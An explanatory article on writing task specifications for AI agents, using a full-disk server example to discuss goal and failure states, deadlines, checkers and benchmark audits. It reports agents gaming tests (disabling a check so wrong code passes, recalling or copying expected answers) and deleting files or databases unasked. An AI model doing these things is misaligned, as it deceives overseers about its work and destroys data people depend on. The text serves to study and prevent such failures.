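# Specifying tasks for AI agents: goal states, failure states, deadlines and budgets

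## What a task specification has to settle

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or calling other software, and choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. Most current agents are built around a large language model. A task specification states in full what counts as success, failure and running out of time or resources. It can be a paragraph of instructions, a formula, a program that scores the agent during training, or a mix of these.

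Engineers were specifying what aircraft and train control systems must do long before language-model agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) reports that industry still mostly writes its requirements in careful prose and keeps formal logic for systems whose malfunction would do too much damage. Prose leaves gaps that a machine may fill badly. In *Defining a Solution*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook, Poole and Mackworth give the example of a delivery robot told to take all of the trash to the garbage can. If the robot cannot be sure what is trash, it may be able to guarantee the result only by taking everything.

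### The example: a full disk

Suppose a server's disk is 92% full and an agent has to bring it below 70%. The agent can archive old logs, which harms nothing. Each attempt takes one hour and has a 50% chance of bringing the disk below 70%. If it fails, nothing changes and the agent can try again. The agent can also delete the largest directory on the disk. This also takes one hour and works 90% of the time, but the other 10% of the time it permanently destroys the only backup of the company's data.

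An administrator who types "free up some space on the server" has settled very little of this. She has not said how much space she needs or by when, and she has not mentioned the backup. The time available also affects which of the two actions is more likely to succeed.

### States, runs, conditions and checkers

A *state* is everything about the agent's environment that matters to the task at one moment. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) describes a state as a set of features, each with a value. Its example is a robot that carries coffee and mail around an office. The robot's world has five features. Its location has four possible values, and the other four features are yes-or-no, such as whether the robot is holding coffee. This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states.

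Somebody has to choose which features make up the state, and the task's conditions can depend only on those features. If the server's state includes only disk usage, a run that archived the logs and a run that deleted the backup can end in the same state, and no condition on states will tell them apart. The state for the disk task needs to include at least the disk usage, whether the backup exists, the time since the start and, if money matters, the amount spent so far.

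A *run* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end. In the textbook's simplest setting, an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. But on the server, two agents that both begin by archiving logs may be in different states an hour later. A specification therefore has to classify runs, including unlucky ones.

A *condition* is a statement that is true or false of a state or of a run. "Disk usage is below 70%" is a condition on states. "The database never went offline" is a condition on runs, because the final state may be the same whether the agent stopped the database for ten minutes and restarted it or never touched it.

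A *checker* is the test, program, model or person that decides whether a condition holds. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes between checking the transcript, the complete record of an attempt, and checking the outcome, the final state of the environment. A checker that examines only the outcome will miss the ten minutes without a database.

### Goals to reach, to keep and to pass through

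Poole and Mackworth classify goals by when their condition must hold. An achievement goal must be true in the final state. A maintenance goal must be true in every state the agent passes through, and safety requirements often have this form. A transient goal, such as "the server goes into maintenance mode", must become true at some point during the run but may lapse afterwards. They also include resource goals, which require the agent to use as little as possible of something, such as fuel or time. A *budget* instead caps what a run may consume, and any run that stays under the cap satisfies it.

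The same condition specifies a different task depending on whether it is an achievement, transient or maintenance goal. As an achievement goal, "disk usage is below 70%" is roughly what the administrator means. As a transient goal, it would be met by a run in which usage dips to 68% while the agent moves files elsewhere, then climbs back to 85% when the agent returns them. As a maintenance goal, it cannot be met because usage starts at 92%.

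It makes no difference whether the administrator requires the backup to exist at the end or at every moment. Nothing can restore this backup once it is lost, so if it exists at the end, it existed all along. The choice matters for damage that an agent can repair, as with the database, where she has to decide whether she minds the interruption.

### The reach-avoid task

In the disk task, the agent must bring about one condition while maintaining another. This common kind of task is called a *reach-avoid task*: the agent has to reach a goal state without first entering a failure state. A *goal state* is any state in which the condition for success holds. A *failure state* is any state that makes the run a failure, whatever happens afterwards. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must get from one place to another while avoiding obstacles. Most real tasks also have a *deadline*,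 T, the last moment at which reaching the goal still counts as success. The agent must then avoid failure states until it reaches a goal state, and it must reach that goal state no later than T.

Temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on runs, has an operator for each of the words that matter here. "Always" (□) requires a condition in every state from now on. "Eventually" (◇) requires it in at least one. "Until" (𝒰) joins two conditions: the one on the left has to stay true until the one on the right becomes true, and the one on the right does have to become true. Everyday English is laxer, since somebody who promises to wait until the bus comes has not promised a bus. A subscript confines an operator to a stretch of time. With F for "this is a failure state", G for "this is a goal state" and ¬ for "not", the formula of Gol (2021), in *Control Synthesis for Parametric Timed Automata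 under Unavoidability Specifications*, is

$$\neg F \;\,\mathcal{U}_{[0,T]}\;\, G$$

The logic strictly needs only one of the three operators, "until". *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Sun and Shoukry, 2022) defines "eventually G" as "true until G", where "true" is a condition that holds in every state, and "always G" as "not eventually not G".

Definitions of the reach-avoid task differ on whether the agent may enter a failure state at the moment it reaches the goal. Gol's definition rules out failure states only before arrival. If the backup is in the largest directory, one delete command frees the space and destroys the backup in the same step, and the run passes because no failure state came earlier. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, require safety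 up to and including the moment of arrival, so the run fails under their definition. The disk task needs this stricter definition, so its specification should count any state that meets both the goal and failure conditions as a failure state.

What happens after arrival is another matter, and neither definition covers it. *Fossil 2.0* (2023), on software for verifying control systems, warns that a system may leave the goal again, and even enter the unsafe region, without breaking a requirement of this kind. An agent that gets the disk to 69% and then tidies up by removing the backup has satisfied the formula. The administrator can end the run, and the agent's access with it, at the moment of arrival. Or she can ask for safety over the whole period, as Sogokon and colleagues and Sun and Shoukry do when they write the task as two requirements joined by "and" (∧):

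$$\Diamond_{[0,T]}\, G \;\wedge\; \Box_{[0,T]}\, \neg F$$

The agent must reach the goal by time T and must avoid failure at every time up to T, including after it reaches the goal. This form is safer for an agent that keeps its access to the server, though it doesn't cover anything after T.

### Four ways for a run to end

A formula of this sort is either true or false of a run. It doesn't distinguish between the runs for which it is false, though the server's owner would see little in common among them.

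| Outcome | On the server | What the administrator can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Usage falls below 70% by the deadline and the backup is intact | Nothing more to do |
| Failure | The backup is gone, whatever the usage | Nothing will restore it |
| Out of time or budget | The deadline passes, or the money runs out, with usage still at 92% and the backup intact | Start again, or allow more |
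| Blocked | The agent has no write access to the archive and no permission to delete, so it stops and reports this | Grant access, change the rules or buy a larger disk |

Engineers who look for faults treat some kinds of failure separately. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) describes a search for runs that break a reach-avoid requirement with a deadline. It treats entering an unsafe state and missing the deadline as two separate sets of failures and works backwards from each.

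The *blocked* outcome, in which the agent stops and reports that no permitted way to the goal remains, is the easiest to forget. If the specification counts it as failure, an agent with no permitted way forward is no worse off for trying a forbidden one, but counting it as success lets the agent stop at the first difficulty. The specification should therefore list it as a separate outcome and require evidence for it. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to long tasks for the company's coding agent, recommends this, and its sample instruction asks the agent to report the paths it tried, the evidence it gathered, the blocker and the input it needs next. The guide also says that reaching a budget limit is not the same as completing the objective.

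*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a proposal for behaviour contracts for business agents, lists qualified abstentions and escalations to a person among the acceptable outcomes, any of which satisfies the contract. That seems right as a judgment of the agent's conduct. But if an administrator asks an agent to free space on a full disk and it escalates instead, the disk is still full, and she can't tell that from a log that records both escalation and completion as "satisfied".

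Existing schemes list different ways for a task to end, and a writer may have to add the ones they leave out. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for agents with limited resources, a contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. It is violated when the use of some resource reaches its limit, expired when time runs out, and terminated when somebody cancels it from outside. None of the four fits an agent that stops because it has no permitted way forward, and none is specific to the loss of a backup.

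The /goal command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a separate model judge after each turn whether the user's condition is not yet met, met or impossible, according to Anthropic's documentation. "Impossible" is close to blocked. There is no verdict for running out of time, and the documentation advises users to write a limit into the condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns". Read literally, that condition is met even if the agent stops after 20 turns with the task unfinished, so a user who wants to know whether the agent finished or reached the limit should ask for that in the report.

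Google Cloud's interface for agents has separate states for completed, failed, cancelled and rejected tasks. Another state marks a task as interrupted, rather than ended, when it needs more information. This suits a blocked agent whose administrator answers messages.

Without a deadline, a task may also never end. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that a standard contract in its system ends in at most one of three ways: void because the starting conditions did not hold, settled because the agent proved its goal, or terminated. Proving that the contract ends at all requires a deadline. Likewise, an agent that keeps archiving logs with no time limit can keep falling short of its goal without the task ever counting as failed.

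### What the person wants, what she wrote, what the checker measures

The administrator wants a server that keeps running and has lost nothing she needs. Her specification requires only that usage is below 70% and the backup is intact by the deadline. The checker tests even less, perhaps using a script that reads the usage figure and looks for a file at the backup's address. The agent could meet the specification and still delete a directory of customer records that she never thought to mention. It could also pass the script's test with an empty file at the right address, which would be a flaw in the measurement rather than in the specification.

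*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes between the task a designer wants, the proxy objective she specifies and what the system does. Someone judging a finished run also needs to consider the checker, because she usually learns what the system did only through it.

Anthropic describes cases from its own testing in which the levels conflict. In one, its model Claude Opus 4.5 was solving a flight-booking problem from a benchmark of simulated customer service. It found a loophole in the airline's policy and so failed the test as written, but in Anthropic's view it had found a better solution for the customer. It is less clear whether the airline would agree, and "what the person wants" is a usable standard only once somebody has decided which person. Another case comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks for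 agents. When a task asked for a script without giving a file path but the tests required a particular one, an agent could do everything the text asked and still fail. The task's author could fix this mismatch by changing either the wording or the tests.

An agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking the state of the world. Anthropic notes that an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The model that judges a /goal condition in Claude Code can mistake a report for the outcome, because it is designed to judge only from the conversation, without running commands or reading files. Anthropic therefore tells users to choose conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate. For the disk, that means having the agent print the usage figure and a listing of the backup after its last action. Even then, the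 evidence reaches the judge through the agent, which is one of the openings for *specification gaming*. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

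## Writing the goal state

To turn a request such as "clean up the server" into a goal that somebody can check, the administrator has to decide five things: the object the agent has to change (the *target*), the property of that object that matters, the value that is good enough, the time at which the property must have that value, and the evidence that will prove it. This order is the easiest because nobody can choose a sensible value before deciding what to measure.

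### What a goal leaves open

Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that work out a sequence of actions in advance, have an exact account of what a goal is. It goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971 and that Shakey, one of the first AI robots, used. Its successor PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, dates from 1998 and gave planning programs a common input format. A goal in these languages is "a partial description of a state", as Lascarides puts it in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh. Course slides from TU Wien (2024) give the rule for STRIPS. If a state *s* is the set of basic statements that are true in it, and a goal *g* is also a set of such statements, then *s* satisfies *g* when

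$$g \subseteq s$$

A state satisfies the goal if it contains every statement in the goal, whatever else it contains. One sample goal in the slides is to be rich and famous, and someone who is rich, famous and in jail satisfies it.

A goal description can fit many states, and all of them count as goal states. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* describes an office robot whose world has 64 possible states, defined by five features. The goal "Sam does not want coffee" fixes one feature and leaves 32 goal states, half of which still have mail waiting in the mail room. Adding "no mail is waiting" leaves 16, but the robot may still be carrying mail. Adding "the robot is not carrying mail" leaves eight, which differ only in where the robot is and whether it is holding coffee. Sam probably doesn't care about either, so the description can leave them out.

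The danger is that the author will forget to list a feature they care about. In a planning problem, the effect of an omission depends on where it occurs. In the starting state, an unlisted statement counts as false, according to Green and Dolejsi's *Problem*, part of a community reference on PDDL. In an action, an unlisted feature stays as it was, which the literature calls the STRIPS assumption. In a goal, an unlisted feature can end up with any value. People who give instructions usually expect something closer to the STRIPS assumption. An administrator who doesn't mention the customer records expects them to be there afterwards, but a planner is free to delete them.

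In a textbook planning problem this does limited harm, because the planner has a complete list of what each action changes and a person can read the plan before it runs. Nobody has such a list for the commands an agent may run on a live server. Green and Dolejsi advise authors to state in the goal what should be false as well as what should be true. For an agent with wide access, most of the conditions that should be false belong in the failure states, along with the side effects the administrator wants to rule out.

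### From "clean up the server" to a goal

The target's name has to refer to one object, and to the same object throughout the run. A server can have several filesystems, which are separate areas of storage with their own usage figures. Suppose the full one is `/data` on a server named `db-2`. "The fullest filesystem" is a poor name for it, because the agent could move files from `/data` until another filesystem is the fullest. If a name fits two objects, the agent has to guess or ask. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* distinguishes asking about an unclear request from holding back for lack of evidence and from passing a decision to a responsible person. The administrator needs to respond differently in each case.

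**The property.** "Clean" might mean no temporary files, no duplicates or more free space. The administrator wants free space, because programs start to fail when they cannot write to the disk, so the property is the share of the filesystem in use. The number of gigabytes deleted would be a poor substitute, because other programs may be filling the disk while the agent empties it. The total size of the remaining files would also be unreliable. On Linux, a deleted file continues to occupy space while a program has it open, so the total can fall while the disk stays just as full.

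**The threshold.** Usage must be below 70%, and the administrator should specify what that is a percentage of. If `/data` has a capacity of 1,000 GB and 920 GB is in use, the agent has to free more than 220 GB. It could also leave every file in place and enlarge the filesystem to 1,320 GB, which brings usage to 69.7%. That may be a good solution, or it may cost more than the administrator wants to spend. Here she rules it out by requiring the filesystem to stay at its present size. A threshold also gives the agent a stopping point, which "free as much space as possible" does not.

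**The time.** The administrator can ask the agent to *reach* the goal state or to *reach it and stay* there. With G for "usage is below 70%", T for the deadline and D for the length of time that the condition has to last, the two versions are

$$\Diamond_{[0,T]}\, G \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Diamond_{[0,T]}\,\Box_{[0,D]}\, G$$

The formula on the right requires usage to stay below 70% for a period of length D that begins no later than T. Suppose ordinary use adds one percentage point a day. An agent that gets the disk to 69.5% satisfies the formula on the left, but the disk is over 70% again the next day. To keep usage below 70% for a week, the agent has to start from below 63%. Checking the result also takes a week, unless the administrator accepts a forecast.

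Requiring the disk to stay below 70% has another drawback. It makes the agent responsible for what other programs write to the disk, and the agent could comply by switching off the database that produces most of the logs. For a single clean-up, it is simpler to require the condition only at the end of the run, which is also how PDDL interprets a goal with no time attached. Keeping the disk below 70% can then be a separate, standing task. PDDL has an operator for this, "always-within", which Planning.wiki explains as a requirement that whenever one condition is true, another becomes true within a set time. The administrator could require that whenever usage goes above 70%, it is back below 70% within a day. If she only needed the space for tonight's data import, she could use "hold-during", which covers a fixed window.

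The evidence that the agent reached the goal state should be a usage reading taken after its last action by a script it cannot edit. The script also needs a rule for when it gets no reading. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* distinguishes four results of a lookup: a value, a successful search that found nothing, a failed search, and an out-of-date value. It forbids replacing a failed search with a default such as zero. On this task, that mistake would be easy to make and hard to notice. If the script cannot connect to `db-2` and records usage as 0%, the agent passes because 0% is below the 70% threshold.

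The goal now reads:

> When the agent reports that it has finished, the filesystem `/data` on server `db-2` is still its present size and is less than 70% full. A script outside the agent's control reads the usage figure from the operating system after the agent's last action. If the script gets no figure, the result is unknown.

This is checkable, but it is only a goal. If an agent has one hour and judges by this goal alone, deleting the largest directory is the better choice because it has a 90% chance of success, compared with 50% for archiving.

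### Scoring the whole final state

One remedy for a partial description is to make it complete. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, did this for a benchmark of customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer simulated by a language model, looks things up and makes changes in the database of a shop or an airline, and has to follow a written policy. At the end, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The score is

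$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the two databases are identical, and the second only if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. In one task a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can have only one of the two, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle to the right credit card and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

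Under this scoring, a record that nobody mentioned has to stay as it was. An agent that also cancels another customer's order fails, even if nobody forbade it. The drawback is that each task can have only one acceptable outcome. If an instruction did not say how the customer preferred to pay, for example, the simulated customer could answer differently from one attempt to the next, and the database would end up different. Yao and colleagues therefore ran the tasks, read what happened and reworded the instructions until they found no more ambiguity. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined every task with a low success rate. An agent that finds a good outcome the annotator missed will still fail, much as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it found a loophole in the airline's policy.

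The administrator can have a script record the contents of the customer records before the run and check afterwards that nothing in them is missing. She cannot require the whole server to be identical, because log files and timestamps change every second.

Even a complete comparison of final states doesn't show how the agent got there. The shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step leaves the same database as one that asks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks an agent's plans and tool calls against formal rules, the agent succeeds only if the environment reflects the intended outcome and the record of tool calls satisfies every rule. One such rule is to check that a passenger has not yet flown before cancelling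 the reservation.

### When the checker accepts a wrong result

Many different code changes can fix the same fault, so benchmarks for programming tasks run the program and test what it does. The best-known example, *SWE-bench* (2023), has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each begins with an issue, which is a user's report of a fault or request for a feature, and the agent has to change the code to resolve it. The tests come from the change that the project's own developers made, and the agent doesn't see them. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, while others already pass and should keep passing, to check that the agent hasn't broken something else. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the originals and removed those with faulty tests or unclear descriptions.

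These tests are a partial description too, so some wrong programs pass them. In one problem, a geometry library raised an error about imaginary coordinates when asked to create a point whose coordinates were real numbers. The developers repaired the faulty check, but an agent disabled it in the mode where the error occurred. The agent's version passed the tests, but it would also accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

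*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, using solutions from three agents. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all the tests in each project, 7.8% of the solutions that had passed failed. They then had a language model write new tests intended to give different results on the agent's solution and the developers' own, and the tests did so in 29.6% of cases.

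A solution can behave differently and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the solutions that behaved differently and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing solutions were wrong, which raised the agents' reported success rates by a little over six percentage points. The agents are now old, so the figures are better evidence about the tests than about what current models get wrong. In 27.3% of the 77 cases, the agent changed more of the program's behaviour than the developers did. Tests that check only for the requested change tend to miss this.

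### When the checker rejects a right result

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the opposite error. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the problem description did not mention, and the other 5.1% had assorted faults. OpenAI's summary describes all of these as tests that reject correct solutions, but its detailed results also count faulty problem descriptions.

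In one of the problems, the agent has to make a diagram tool read the type annotations in Python code. The developers had written a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The issue does not mention that name, so an agent that calls its function anything else fails before any test can check its work. In another problem, the developers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three, but the problem description covers only one.

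The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which a strong model kept failing. Faulty tests would be more common among such problems. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty. That is still a lot, and the faulty problems were concentrated among those that separated the best models from one another.

OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which two groups then reviewed. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but this excludes any faults the filter missed, because the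 445 unflagged tasks got no deeper review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's audit of the full set, which found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. This lower figure need not conflict with OpenAI's, because OpenAI also counted tasks as broken if their tests let incomplete work pass.

Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on these 731 tasks. If about 30% were broken, the models must have passed some of the broken ones. Weak tests explain part of this, and knowledge of the expected answer may explain more, because it helps a model pass tests that reject other correct solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter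 from the software's release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

According to OpenAI, many of the faults arose because developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and never meant them as a standard for every possible solution. The administrator could easily make the same mistake. If she has freed the disk by hand before, she may write a script that looks for compressed logs in `/archive/2026`, where she put them. An agent that archives the logs to another server will then fail her script even if the disk is down to 60%. She would do better to base the script on the goal, then test it on a good result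 she reached another way and on bad ones, starting with a server the agent hasn't touched.

### Goals without a yes-or-no test

Suppose the administrator also wants a good report on why the disk filled up. No single measurement can show whether a report is good, so the usual approach is a *rubric*, a list of separate questions that a person or a model answers about the result, often with points for each. Some of the questions are ordinary conditions that a script can check, such as whether the report names the five largest directories, whether its figures match the system's and whether it fits on a page. Others need judgment, such as whether the explanation accounts for the figures and whether a colleague could act on it.

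These two kinds of question should be scored separately, because a single total can let a clear, well-organised report pass with an invented figure in it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* proposes that code check the definite requirements and a model grade the rest against a rubric. A run must pass both. An inconclusive grade counts as a failure on a safety rule, but on a quality rule it is left out of the average and reported separately. The proposal has no controlled experiment behind it, but the division has a long history in planning. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended PDDL so that users could mark goals as strong, which a plan must achieve, or soft, which count towards its quality.

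Unlike an exact comparison, a rubric can accept good reports that its author didn't anticipate. It also shows where a weak report fell short. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its first audit and points to GDPval, in which experts write tasks from their own fields and trained reviewers judge each solution as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach expensive but increasingly necessary.

The loss is in consistency, and the SWE-Bench Pro audit gives some idea of its size. Both groups of reviewers examined the same 286 tasks using the same fault categories, which the engineers had been trained to apply, but their counts of broken tasks differed by 49. The engineers' judgments about the kind of fault overlapped with the agent review's in 74% of cases. The engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent review. Whether a programming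 task is broken is a narrower question than whether a report is good, so the administrator should expect graders of her report to disagree at least as much.

She also has to choose a pass mark so the agent knows whether to stop or revise. If the pass mark is 7 out of 10 and graders typically differ by a point, many reports that score 6 or 7 will pass or fail depending on who grades them. She can have two graders score the reports near the pass mark, or make whatever she cares about most a condition that every report must meet, rather than part of the score.

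## Writing the failure states

The administrator's goal requires `/data` on `db-2` to be less than 70% full and the same size as before. It doesn't mention the backup, the customer records or the database, so an agent could meet the goal and still ruin all three. She therefore also needs a list of failure states.

### What happens to the things a goal omits

Leaving something out may do no harm, because the agent may never affect it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when harm is certain. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. A robot is given an objective that includes only J of them (J < L). The attributes depend on the same limited resources, so at some point increasing one reduces another. The robot maximizes its objective within those limits, and nobody intervenes.

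The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, the total can rise at first, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at 0. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

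Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. First, if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value, though that value may be tolerable. Second, for the person's losses to have no limit, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable. Under those conditions, the losses are unlimited whichever attributes the objective omits and however the robot optimises it.

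"Free as much space as possible" comes close to this model. Every file on `/data` takes up some of the 1,000 GB that could otherwise be free, so an agent that follows the instruction to the end will delete everything nobody told it to keep. The 70% threshold doesn't fit the model, because the agent can stop once it has freed a little over 220 GB. *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* calls this kind of solution satisficing, meaning good enough rather than the best. The threshold limits how much the agent has to delete, but doesn't determine which files it deletes.

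The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) notes a concern about how far the paper's results apply to real settings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that the danger of leaving something out of a specification depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. For example, an agent that can only read files cannot delete a backup, however poorly its task is specified.

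Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem is solved if the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its present value, because any gain on a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain for the person. They warn that this is difficult, because there are probably many such attributes and nobody knows them all. The administrator therefore has to name the losses she can think of and set a default for everything else.

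### Finding the failures

She should begin with the losses that nobody can reverse. If the agent stops the database, she can restart it, add a rule and run the task again. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes specification as a repeated process in which designers correct the objective after each mistake. In its example, a factory robot breaks expensive equipment, and correcting the robot's objective afterwards doesn't repair the equipment. On `db-2`, the irreversible losses include the backup, any customer records that have no other copy, and the secrecy of anything the agent sends to an outside machine. She can leave out harmless irreversible changes, such as deleting a temporary file.

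Engineers use hazard analysis to find failures that don't come to mind easily. One method is STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed for complex systems such as aircraft. The analyst first lists the unacceptable losses and the conditions that could lead to them. For each action a controller can perform, the analyst then asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, perform it in the wrong circumstances, perform it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

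In the disk example, the administrator can use these questions to find three conditions that the agent must meet for archiving old logs to be harmless. It must check the copy before deleting the original, must not treat a partial copy as complete if copying stops halfway, and must leave alone any log that a program is still writing to. She would probably not have thought of all three by asking what could go wrong with archiving.

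Past incidents also suggest failures to list. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of agents deleting entire production databases and their backups in seconds. Its benchmark checks coding agents for 11 kinds of misbehaviour, including deleting files without being asked, modifying unrelated files and making unnecessary changes to the computing environment. In tests of two agent frameworks with models from 2025, agents deleted files without being asked in 8–24% of file-management tasks, but in at most 0.5% of tasks that involved writing code. The disk task is much closer to file management than to writing code.

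The administrator needs to edit the list before using it. One of the 11 checks is whether the agent achieved its task, but an agent that leaves the disk at 92% has not necessarily entered a failure state. The deletion check compares the files at the start with those at the end, so it would miss a file that the agent deleted and then restored.

### Forbidding a state, an action or a rate

If the administrator forbids the *state* in which the backup is missing, her rule covers every way of losing it, including ones she hasn't thought of. But a checker can report the loss only after it has happened. The rule also allows an agent to risk the backup, as long as the backup survives. An agent that deletes the largest directory keeps the backup nine times out of ten, and in those runs it doesn't break the rule.

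If she forbids the *action* of deleting that directory, software can refuse the command before it runs. But a rule about actions covers only the actions it names. An agent forbidden to delete the backup could still overwrite it, or move it to temporary storage that the server wipes at the next restart.

A rule about states can also miss the move to temporary storage, because the backup still exists when the agent finishes. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies planning problems in which some condition must stay false throughout the plan, and shows how a planner can learn which states inevitably lead to that condition. The administrator can identify such states by hand for the cases she knows about. Here, she can count the backup as lost as soon as it is in storage that the server wipes automatically.

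Limiting the *rate* of an event makes sense when nobody can prevent the event entirely. A busy database drops some requests on an ordinary day, so forbidding any failed request would make almost every run a failure. She could instead allow no more than one failed request in 1,000. A rate can also apply across many runs, where small risks add up. If she had ten servers like `db-2` and let an agent delete the largest directory on each, she would have a 65% chance of losing at least one backup, assuming the losses are independent.

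### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

The administrator can list what the agent must not do and allow everything else, or list what it may do and forbid everything else. The two approaches are mathematically equivalent, since Hirsch and colleagues define avoidance as staying inside a permitted region, which can be everything outside an obstacle. But nobody can list everything on a server, so the choice determines what happens when she forgets something. The agent may do anything she leaves off a forbidden list, and she may find out from the damage. If she leaves something off a permitted list, the agent has to stop and report that it is blocked, and she can then add the missing item.

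This makes a permitted list the safer choice for an agent with wide access. Turner and colleagues mention earlier work by Zhang and others that uses a whitelist (a permitted list), but object that designers may be unable to specify all the relevant constraints. This objection is strong against relying on a forbidden list but weaker against a permitted list, because leaving something off a permitted list usually loses time rather than data.

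Entries in a permitted list should name objects as well as actions, such as "compress logs in `/data/logs` that are more than 30 days old and move them to the archive". An entry like "run shell scripts" lets the agent do anything a script can do. Even a permitted action can cause a loss. If the archive and the backup share a disk, for example, archiving too much could leave no room for the next backup. It is therefore best to combine the permitted list with a short list of forbidden states that covers the worst losses.

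### Making "nothing else changes" the default

AI researchers first encountered the assumption that nothing else changes when they tried to describe actions in logic. They had to state what an action leaves alone as well as what it changes. A program can't conclude that a box stays the same colour when it is moved unless the description of the move includes this, and the list of things that moving a box doesn't affect is endless. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this *frame problem* in 1969. The STRIPS assumption, that an action changes only what its description lists, avoids the problem for actions, but a planner can still change anything that the goal leaves out.

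In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues extend the default from actions to goals. They define a side effect as any change to the state that the goal didn't explicitly call for. In their simplest method, the planner looks for the plan with the fewest side effects.

They also show why counting side effects is not enough. In one test, a robot truck has to reach a factory, but it leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter those squares. A beaver and a raccoon have three possible goals between them, such as reaching a tree. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary plan caused 17 side effects and blocked all three goals. The plan with the fewest side effects caused 13 and still blocked all three. A plan chosen to block as few goals as possible blocked one. Finding that plan took 38 seconds rather than half a second, and the researchers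 had to supply the animals' possible goals.

Counting changes would be just as misleading on the server, because archiving 10,000 old logs may inconvenience nobody, while deleting one encryption key could make the backup unreadable. The administrator should ask who uses the server and what they will need to do after the agent finishes. The agent needs to preserve other users' options as well as its own. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where it can reach the object but shorter agents can't. An agent with full access to the server could similarly move files to a directory that nobody else can open.

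### Penalties for side effects

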